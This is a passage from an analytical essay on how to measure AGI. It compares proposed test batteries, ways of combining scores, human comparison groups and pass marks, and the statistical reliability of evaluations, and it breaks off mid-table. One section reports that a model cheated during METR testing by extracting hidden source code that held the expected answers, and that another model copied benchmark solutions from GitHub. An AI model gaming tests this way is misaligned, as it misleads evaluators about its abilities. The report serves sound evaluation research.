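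Another contortion is to give a model a search tool because the model tends to make up facts. The tool improves the answers but hides how unreliable the model's own recall is. A database of facts also doesn't replace a memory of what the system itself has done.

A critic could reply that memory tools deserve credit. If AGI depends on what a system can do, as Morris and colleagues argue, it shouldn't matter whether a phone number is in a file or in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a proper long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the weights, so they don't object to all extra components. Their rules on tools also vary, since they turn search off for common sense and memory storage but leave it on for current affairs. The storage instructions don't mention notes that a system saves by itself.

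The critic has the better argument if the system decides what to save and finds it again without human help. The saved notes would then be part of the system, just as a person's memory is part of the person. If a system could pass all the storage tasks this way, with weeks of other work in between, it would be hard to say which ability it lacked, though it might still be slow or expensive. Testers could report scores with and without the memory software, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra.

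### How far human psychology supports the test

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They refer readers to two critical papers from 2019, one by Canivez and Youngstrom and one by Wasserman, but don't answer them. Their co-author Kevin McGrew has spent years developing the theory, so he is well qualified to adapt it but not a neutral judge of it. If the theory groups abilities wrongly, the ten headings and their weights might have to change. That would affect the profile and the total more than the results of individual tasks, because GPT-5 would still be unable to recall a phone number from an earlier session however its abilities were grouped.

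Evidence for CHC theory also doesn't automatically support this version of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed for people, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI, which were substantial. The speed score draws on three of CHC's broad abilities, so each counts for less than it would alone. The appendix lists a matching CHC ability for deduction and induction, but not for theory of mind, planning or adaptation.

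Visual processing includes three points for generating images and short videos. The authors acknowledge that people need tools to make the more complicated images, but they consider turning an idea into a picture an important part of modern intelligence. The test is meant to describe well-educated adults, but one without software would fail this part because they couldn't produce a realistic video of a bear catching a fish.

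A more serious objection is that CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that reasoning tests necessarily predict how well an AI does on other mental tests, as such tests do for people, so they give reasoning no extra weight.

The same doubt applies within each ability. A system can earn both science points with top marks in physics and chemistry exams, even if it knows no biology. The authors say they want to test for appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. As with the bar exam, though, a good mark may reveal less about a machine's other knowledge than about a person's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the general point that separate evidence is needed to show that a human test measures the same ability in a machine, even when the procedure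 is standardised.

The material is also in English and often American. An educated Brazilian who speaks only Portuguese would lose most of the reading and writing points, but that wouldn't mean she lacked general intelligence. The bias probably favors language models, since they learn from a great deal of English text and may do worse in other languages. Hendrycks and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures. Translation alone wouldn't be enough, because questions about rhymes, palindromes and missing letters would need new versions.

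Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, welcomes the move from single benchmarks to a profile but objects that the battery is still a flat checklist, on which a system with no long-term memory loses only ten points. Reynolds also objects that testers examine each system only once. Hendrycks and colleagues had already noted that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile, while others, including *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), would combine the ten scores differently.

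As long as AGI requires a score of 100%, a system without memory can't qualify under any weighting, but with a lower threshold it could qualify under some weightings. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could score above 95% while failing nearly half of the storage tasks.

### What has changed since GPT-5

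The paper is a preprint, and no peer-reviewed version has been found. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) dates the preprint's third version to December 2025. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. No scores from other testers have been found for 2026 models, so the 57% score is for a model more than a year old.

Newer results on other tests are relevant to some of the points GPT-5 lost. The appendix relates the adaptation point to ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize describes as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. The best models scored below 1% in the spring of 2026 and close to 100% by November. A current model could probably earn this point, but the card-sorting test might still be difficult for it, because the test's rule changes without warning while the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same.

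There is less sign of progress in spatial ability. To earn one of the working-memory points, a model must score above 90% on a version of MindCube, a test that shows a scene from a few angles and asks where things are or how the scene would look from elsewhere. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 59.7%, compared with 38.8% for the earlier GPT-4o. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that people score about 95% and that frontier models still score far lower, although it relied on a public leaderboard that may not include the newest models.

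Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* describes a similar gap on mental rotation and folding, where people score about 82%. Its model scores come from the benchmark's original paper, so they are weak evidence about 2026 models. The battery requires 80% on this test, so the average person would barely pass.

To earn the points for factual accuracy, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on the SimpleQA test. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that, on a different test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 54% of answers right but had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right with a rate of 58%. These rates aren't comparable with SimpleQA's, and both models date from late 2025. The results still support the decision to score accuracy separately from knowledge,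 since the model that answered more questions correctly also had the higher hallucination rate.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close all of these gaps except long-term storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough. The evidence on storage has hardly improved. GPT-6 Astra did better on ARC-AGI-3 with memory features that preserve its reasoning during a game, but this is closer to working memory than to recalling a name after two days. Testing a current system on the storage tasks would take little more than a week and no special equipment.

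## Choosing the human comparison, the weights and the pass mark

Suppose a model recalled 15 of the 20 words in Hendrycks and colleagues' storage test. It would miss the 90% mark but might beat most adults. To decide what the result means for AGI, the tester has to choose which people to compare the model with, how much the task counts and what overall result is good enough. Each choice can change the verdict on the same model.

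### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which makes comparison with humans central. They argue that earlier proposals, including those by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties and two composite ones. The basic faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer is probably wrong. Executive functions help people pursue goals, for instance by planning, resisting an impulse or changing course. The composite faculties are problem solving and social cognition, which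 each require several basic faculties at once.

This list differs a good deal from the one based on CHC theory. Mathematics has no separate heading, and knowledge of the world comes under memory. Memory also includes some abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues don't score separately, such as remembering to buy milk when you reach the shop and discarding outdated information. Speed isn't a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but testers are supposed to measure it alongside everything else.

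The test tasks should be private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. People then do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools.

Burnell and colleagues want the comparison group to be a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the US). They set this requirement because many real tasks depend on knowledge and skills that develop fully only in adulthood. But they don't specify which countries the sample should represent. Finishing school is a privilege in some countries, so the same rule could select quite different groups depending on where it is applied.

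For each faculty, the tester calculates the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would count as AGI, but they describe three possibilities. A system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten can match "at least 50% of the human sample". One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures everything people can do.

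A system that does at least as well as half the sample on each faculty may still match fewer than half the people on all the faculties together, since someone with a poor memory may reason very well.

Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. If nearly all adults can name at least 99 of 100 everyday objects, a system that names 97 will rank near the bottom, though few users would notice the difference. Testers should therefore publish the raw scores as well.

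### What the competition produced

Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. To fill them, Google DeepMind ran a competition in March and April 2026 with Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. In the blog post announcing *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the company invited tests of those four faculties and of executive functions, and offered $200,000 in prizes, half of it for the four best entries overall.

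One of those four was GAUGE, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer. GAUGE tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. The designers ran it on eight models, but the press release includes no scores.

Another entry, Turn Bench, won a prize for executive functions. One of its designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In its farm games, the player can gather resources or spend several turns building a farm that produces them later, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, a Claude Haiku model called starting a farm "a critical mistake" because it could no longer finish the farm in time, but kept building. In the battle games, players have to discover which creatures are strong against which, and in some versions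 the strengths reverse mid-game.

All five people who tried the battle games found them trivial, which suggests that the models lack something most people have. But five people are too few to show whether a model belongs at the 2nd percentile or the 20th. The designer also acknowledges that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real work and that its scores have not been shown to hold up when the prompts change.

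The same designer suggests using bets to measure metacognition, since a model's stated confidence may not affect what it does. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3 and declining to answer costs nothing. A model that maximises its expected winnings should then answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If the model does behave this way, a tester could work out its confidence by varying the stakes and seeing when it answers.

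*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a planning test in which models schedule employees' shifts. A program calculates the best possible schedule, and each model gets a score from 0 to 100 for how close it comes. GPT-5.4 came second with an average of 71.4 across small, medium and large schedules, and Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth with 63.1. On the large schedules alone, Opus scored 47.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 31.2. Which of the two ranks higher as a planner therefore depends on how much weight the large schedules get.

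None of these three accounts reports results from a large sample of people. The shift-scheduling test compares models with a perfect answer, and a model could fall well short of that and still beat every human manager. The entries offer ways to test neglected abilities, but the published evidence isn't enough to place a system on the distribution of human scores.

### Which people to compare with

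The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, set a much higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires an AGI to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Proposal | People in the comparison | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A large representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education | A percentile in each of ten faculties, with no single pass mark |
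| Hendrycks and colleagues | A "well-educated adult", with no single sample behind the description | 100% across ten abilities |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th percentile in every occupation |

Suppose a system drafts contracts better than 95% of adults who finished school, but worse than most lawyers. It would do very well by DeepMind's comparison and fail the Forecasting Research Institute's. Morris and colleagues would also compare it with people who can draft contracts, because their percentiles include only people with the relevant skill.

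The choice of comparison group matters less for abilities that nearly everyone has. For example, a system that can't remember a new name for a few days does worse than typical members of any of these groups.

If AGI means the ability to do the range of mental tasks that people can do, including learning new ones, a broad sample of adults seems the best comparison. It includes people who are good at different things and doesn't require anyone to have trained for a particular job. Comparing a system with the best professionals in every field is useful for predicting how much work it could take over. But no single person could meet that standard, which is also a drawback of the definition in OpenAI's charter.

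Whichever group testers choose, they should also report how much its members' scores vary. "Human level" could mean the average score, the score that nearly everyone reaches or the best score anyone achieves, and these can be far apart on tests where people differ widely.

### How ten scores become one

Choosing which abilities to list also sets their weights, even if nobody discusses them. Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten abilities equally, but three of them concern memory (working memory, storage and retrieval), so memory makes up 30% of the total and on-the-spot reasoning 10%. GPT-5 scores 57%, and 22 of the 43 points it misses are for memory. Averaging the three memory scores into one and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally would raise its total to 65%.

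We also have to decide how far a strength should make up for a weakness. Suppose one system scores 50% on both of two abilities, while another scores 100% on one and zero on the other. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 50% for both systems. To favour the balanced one, we could take the square root of each score before averaging, then square the result. The balanced system still gets 50%, but the lopsided one gets 25%, because (√1 + √0)/2 is 0.5, and 0.5 squared is 0.25.

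This is an example of a power mean. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, written as fractions, the formula is:

M = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much an uneven profile lowers the overall score. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and when it is 0.5, it gives the square-root version. The formula is undefined when *p* is zero, but as *p* approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. An exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes unevenness even more. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

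The table applies these rules to GPT-5's ten published scores. The last column shows the results if GPT-5 had earned three of the ten points for long-term memory storage instead of none.

| Rule | Exponent | GPT-5 | With three storage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 57% | 60% |
| Power mean | 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | Towards minus infinity | 0% | 30% |

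The geometric mean is zero because GPT-5's storage score is zero, so its other nine scores have no effect. The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, as Reynolds objected, because the zero lowers the score by only ten points.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (October 2025), Fares Fourati, a researcher at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, averages the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1, because no single exponent is obviously right. GPT-5 scores about 24% on this measure and GPT-4 about 7%. A system with the same score in every ability would get that score overall, so a big drop from the arithmetic mean indicates an uneven profile.

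Zeros are awkward for this measure, because a negative exponent would mean dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with one in a million. As a result, he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of zero. (He also starts from the alternative total of 58%.)

The geometric mean of 16% depends almost entirely on the replacement value. If he had used one in a thousand, it would have been 31%. The score averaged over all the exponents is less sensitive and would have risen from 24% to about 29%.

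Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% on his measure than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on a set of difficult language puzzles, close to its 7% on his measure. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale and he uses a different benchmark for each model. The scores could also diverge. A model with full marks in nine abilities and zero for storage would score about 38% on Fourati's measure, however well it did on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 is now close to full marks on ARC-AGI-2, and no published evidence shows that it can pass the storage tasks.

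### When a strength should offset a weakness

Fourati thinks a system that fails completely at long-term memory or perception can't be general, however high its average score. He compares general intelligence to an engineered system limited by its weakest part, and cites research suggesting that poor working memory or slow processing can limit people's reasoning.

The case of Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, partly supports this view. After the operation he could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events, yet he still scored above average on an intelligence test. An average of his abilities would have fairly reflected his reasoning, but it would have hidden the memory loss that left him needing care for the rest of his life.

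The geometric mean is less suitable for perception. A person blind from birth would score zero on most tests of visual processing, and a deaf person would on most tests of hearing. The geometric mean would put their general intelligence at zero, which is plainly wrong. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

A strength should offset a weakness in the overall score only if it also does so when the system performs a task. A slow worker who makes few mistakes may get as much done as a fast one who has to correct many. Someone who can't see a diagram may be able to work from a description. But better reasoning doesn't help a system use an instruction it was given last week and can't recall, unless it wrote the instruction down.

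A mixed rule would fit these cases better than a single exponent. Testers could set a minimum score for each ability that no other can replace, probably including reasoning, learning and some way of keeping new information, and then average the rest. They would need evidence to decide which abilities are essential. Researchers could, for example, compare systems that differ mainly in memory and measure how much worse those with weaker memory do on projects lasting several days. Burnell and colleagues say that no one has yet done this sort of work, linking each faculty to performance on real tasks.

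Another weakness of strict rules is that the result depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. When Fourati applied a geometric mean to the parts of GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning score, the score fell from 70% to 19%, mainly because of the zero for adaptation. Hearing fell from 60% to nearly zero because GPT-5 failed at several parts, including rhythm and music. Fourati sees these drops as a sign that the original scores are inflated, but they are at least as much a problem for his method, since almost any system or person will have a zero somewhere if we divide the abilities finely enough. A weighted arithmetic mean avoids the problem, because splitting an ability into parts doesn't change the total as long as the parts' weights add up to the original weight.

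### How many people would pass

A natural pass mark for AGI is the human median in every ability. Half of all people reach the median in any one ability, but if the ten abilities were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would reach it in all ten.

In reality, human abilities are related. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. About 1 person in 11 would then pass.

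We can derive this figure by imagining that each person draws 11 random numbers from the same bell curve. Their score on the first ability is the first number minus the eleventh, their score on the second is the second number minus the eleventh, and so on. Any two scores correlate at 0.5 because they share the eleventh number. The median score is zero, so a person is above the median in all ten abilities only if the eleventh number is the lowest of the 11. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

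By the same reasoning, only 1 person in 11 would be below the median in all ten faculties. A system exactly at the median in every faculty would therefore outperform about 9% of people in all ten at once, not 50%. With the same correlations, roughly 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten.

A high standard may still be reasonable. Someone might want to reserve the term AGI for a system that at least matches the typical person in every ability, and requiring the median in all ten is a clear way to express that. They should then say that the system matches typical human performance in each ability. Calling it "as intelligent as an average person" would understate its performance, because the average person would not reach the median in all ten.

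A tester who wanted most people to pass could set a lower minimum for each ability. If the minimum were the 10th percentile for each of the ten abilities, about 60% of people would pass under the same assumptions. The tester could also require a higher overall average, so that a system couldn't qualify by barely meeting each minimum.

### Asking experts to set the mark

A percentile pass mark depends on how well other people do. In a driving test, by contrast, examiners decide beforehand what a safe driver must be able to do, so a candidate who drives dangerously fails even if everyone else that day was worse.

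Expert panels often set the pass mark for professional exams. The best-known procedure is the Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff. Each panel member imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of getting each question right. The sum of a member's estimates is the score they expect the candidate to get, and the average of these sums across the panel becomes the pass mark.

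For example, three judges might consider four memory tasks like those in Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery and imagine an adult whose memory is just good enough for ordinary life. The estimates are invented.

| Task, two days later | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a phone number | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Recall the gist of a story | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Recall 18 words out of 20 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
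| Use someone's new weight without a reminder | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| **Expected number of tasks passed** | **2.1** | **1.9** | **2.3** |

The average is 2.1 out of 4, so the pass mark would be about 53%. If these estimates were right, requiring all four tasks would demand much more than an adequate human memory. A real panel would have more judges and many more questions. Its members would usually discuss their estimates, and might see how candidates did before revising them.

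The method still relies on judgement, but it makes that judgement public. Experts often find it hard to predict how a weaker candidate will do, and another panel may arrive at a different mark. For AGI, the judges would also need a clear idea of the borderline candidate. People don't agree on any examples of a machine that only just qualifies, so the judges would do better to imagine a person who only just has each ability. They could check their estimates against results from a sample like DeepMind's. The panel should include people who don't work for AI developers, and it should set the mark before anyone tests the system.

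The result also applies only within a single ability. With one Angoff mark for the whole battery, a good mathematics score could make up for having no memory, so a panel that considered memory essential would have to set a separate mark for it.

### Requiring several tests at once

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids combining scores in its definition of "weakly general AI", which it wrote to settle a forecasting question. A single system has to meet four conditions:

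- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition;
- score at least 90% on a demanding set of Winograd schemas, which are questions about what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
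- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. This condition is meant to exclude a bundle of four specialised programs.

The rule names the tests and most of the pass marks, so two people applying it would usually agree, and a system can't make up for failing at the game by excelling at mathematics. But a system that fails any one condition fails the whole definition, so every condition has to be a good one. The limit on SAT exams is a sensible precaution against memorised answers, but outsiders can rarely check whether a model meets it, and a model that has read hundreds of old exams would fail however good it was at mathematics. A model might also fail by showing too much knowledge in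 the Turing test.

The four conditions also cover only a small sample of human abilities. None of them requires the system to remember anything from one week to the next, so GPT-5's complete failure at long-term memory storage wouldn't count against it.

Testers can check a rule like this by applying it to people first. At most a quarter of the students who take the SAT could meet the mathematics condition, and fewer would meet all four conditions. If most people in a representative sample fail the rule, a machine's failure isn't good evidence that it lacks general intelligence. If some of the people who pass have an obvious gap in their abilities, the rule needs another condition.

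## Checking that scores are repeatable

Suppose the pass mark on a reasoning test is 55% and a system scores 60%. With different questions, another grader or a second attempt, the same system might have scored 52% and failed. Testers therefore have to find out how much a score changes when they repeat the test, and what makes it change.

### The sample of questions

A tester who asks a sample of 100 reasoning questions usually wants to know how the system would do on all questions of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error, which is the typical gap between a sample's score and the score on all such questions. If a system gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 60% on 100 questions, that is √(0.24/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends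 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50% to 70%, so the score doesn't clearly show that the system would get more than 55% on all such questions.

The formula doesn't work for questions that come in groups, such as five questions about one passage, because a system that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong. Suppose the 100 questions form 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The square of the standard error is then three times as large (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3), and the standard error rises to 8.5 points. On DROP, a reading benchmark, Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game also form a group.

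The simple formula also fails near 0% and 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a system that gets ten out of ten questions right, although a system that succeeds only 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing the same. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a coding benchmark, where Claude Opus 5 solved 50 of the 51 tasks in the hardest part. The simple formula would put its true success rate on those tasks between 94% and an impossible 102%, while the Wilson interval runs from 90% to 99.7%. Anyone who sets a pass mark of 100% needs to allow for this uncertainty.

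When two systems answer the same questions, Miller advises comparing them question by question. Suppose one scores 60% and the other 70% on the same 100 questions, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Treating the scores as unrelated gives the difference an interval of −3 to 23 points, which includes zero. The paired comparison narrows it to 1 to 19 points, so the second system is probably better.

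The people in a human baseline are a sample too. If a system outscores 50 of 100 people, its percentile has a standard error of five points, even if its own score is exact.

### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a system can solve a task once and fail it the next time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave 500 programming tasks to three models, each with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran every combination ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an improvement of two or three points in a single run may be luck. Turning the randomness setting to zero didn't remove the variation, partly because of rounding and how computers process many requests at once. Miller advises against using zero because it can change the behaviour the tester wants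 to measure.

The average also doesn't show how dependable a system is. A system with an independent 80% chance of solving each task on each run will solve a given task in all of five runs only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Another system could also average 80% by always solving four-fifths of the tasks and never solving the rest, and it would solve 80% of the tasks in all five runs.

Real systems fall between these extremes. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and solved 49.1% of the tasks in all of five attempts. If every attempt at every task had had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved only 10% of the tasks all five times. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% and solved 15.5% in all five attempts. Testers have to measure the share of tasks solved in every attempt, because they can't calculate it from the average.

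*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes the same thing with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. Of the two systems that average 80%, the first would have a value of zero and the second a value of one.

Repeating the same tasks has limited benefits. Miller calculates that if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, running each task four times instead of once halves the square of the standard error, but even unlimited runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of tasks, so after several runs it is better to add new tasks.

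### Wording and harness

Benchmarks usually phrase each question in only one way. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rewords problems without changing the correct answer, and separately counts how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. These changes can cancel out in the overall score. If 10 of 60 right answers became wrong and 10 of 40 wrong answers became right, the score would still be 60%, although a fifth of the results had changed.

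*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that with each added rewording, models gave the same answer across all versions for fewer questions. Some of this decline is inevitable, since each extra version is another chance to answer differently, and repeating the original wording might produce some of it too. To separate the effect of rewording from variation between runs, testers need to use several wordings and run each one several times.

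Estimates of how much the harness matters vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found a 28-point difference, from 56% to 84%, for one Claude Opus model on a test for AI assistants. But in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found differences of at most eight points for the same model, and could distinguish only the largest from chance. Their harnesses differed more in token use, by up to a factor of 40 per solved task.

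Testers have no standard way to correct for the harness's effect on a score, so they have to try more than one harness and publish the score with each. The effect is an error only when someone attributes the score to the model alone.

### Agreement between graders

A program can check a numerical answer, but a person or an AI model usually has to grade a plan or an essay. The obvious way to check whether the grades are repeatable is to have two graders mark the same answers and count how often they agree. That count can be misleading, because graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance.

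Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the most that the graders could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 86 of 100 answers, and each passes 90. If each passed answers at random at that rate, both would pass the same answer 81% of the time and both would fail it 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.22, which is poor. If each had passed only 50 answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

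*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which two people grading AI agents agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A program that searched for expected phrases agreed with them at 0.049, barely better than chance. A single AI grader reached 0.567, but a panel of three reached 0.432, so adding graders doesn't necessarily help. Kappa suits two graders who both mark every answer, while Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, can handle larger panels, missing marks and scales such as 1 to 5.

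Graders who rank answers similarly may still differ in how strict they are. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), such differences between AI graders accounted for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores when one grader marked one response per question. A grader who is equally strict with every system won't change the systems' order, but may push one of them below a pass mark. Testers should therefore publish each grader's average mark as well as kappa. Rewording the graders' instructions isn't a reliable way to improve agreement, since *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of the wording and found none that consistently helped. These checks are especially important for the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves some grading decisions to readers.

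### Faulty questions

Repeating a test doesn't reveal errors in its answer key, because each error produces the same wrong mark every time. If the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, a system that answers every question correctly will score 90% however often it takes the test.

Benchmarks written by experts can contain such errors too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a collection of problems that can take researchers hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The updated version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

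*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that takes tasks from real software projects and marks solutions with hidden tests. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken, while engineers, working five to a task, identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

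Some of the hidden tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, so correct solutions failed. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed, which may help explain how the best models had reached 80.3% on a benchmark with so many broken tasks. Because these errors can raise or lower a score, we can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI has a stake in how people judge coding models. Its detailed review covered only the flagged tasks, so it may have missed some faults.

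Dan and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI, later repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total. Of the repairs, 223 changed only the files used for grading, so the 66% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the original scores were wrong. Their method of checking new instructions would suit an AGI test. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution worked from the revised instructions alone, and the team accepted the revision only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

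### When the scoring rule matters more than the sample

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

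| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the usual rule, the true value could plausibly be as high as 40 hours because of sampling error. Changing the rule moves the estimate itself past 270 hours, with no change in what the model did. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

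More data wouldn't show which scoring rule is right. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shrink with averaging, such as those from questions, wordings and repeated runs, from the effects of fixed choices such as the scoring method. Testers should report how much the result changes when those choices change. An AGI test should normally count cheating as failure, because a stolen answer doesn't show that the system can do the task. But the system might have been able to do it honestly, so preventing cheating is better. SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers cut off internet access after a model had copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

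### When the model or the test changes

A company can update a model without changing its product name, so a later tester may examine a different system without knowing it. Tests also change. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it updated another 53. The new collection has more long tasks, but a difference between an old score and a new one could now come from a change in the model or in the test.

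To tell whether a score changed because of the model or the test, testers can give the same questions to both versions of the model, or give both versions of the test to the same model. They should publish any change in the score with the exact model identifier, the test version and the date. They should also save the model's answers, because the company may withdraw the old model.

### Dividing the error among its sources

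Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates how much each source of error contributes to the total. The tester first decides what to compare, such as models, then separates lasting differences between them from differences that depend on the questions, harnesses or graders. A question that suits a particular model can change the models' order, while one that is equally hard for every model doesn't affect it.

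As an invented example, suppose the lasting differences between a group of models have a variance of 16. Some models work better with particular harnesses, which adds an error variance of 12 divided by the number of harnesses. The choice of tasks adds another 800 divided by the number of tasks, and we can ignore other errors. The reliability coefficient is the lasting variance divided by the total variance, so it is 1 for a test with no error.

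| Design | Error from tasks | Error from harnesses | Reliability coefficient | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
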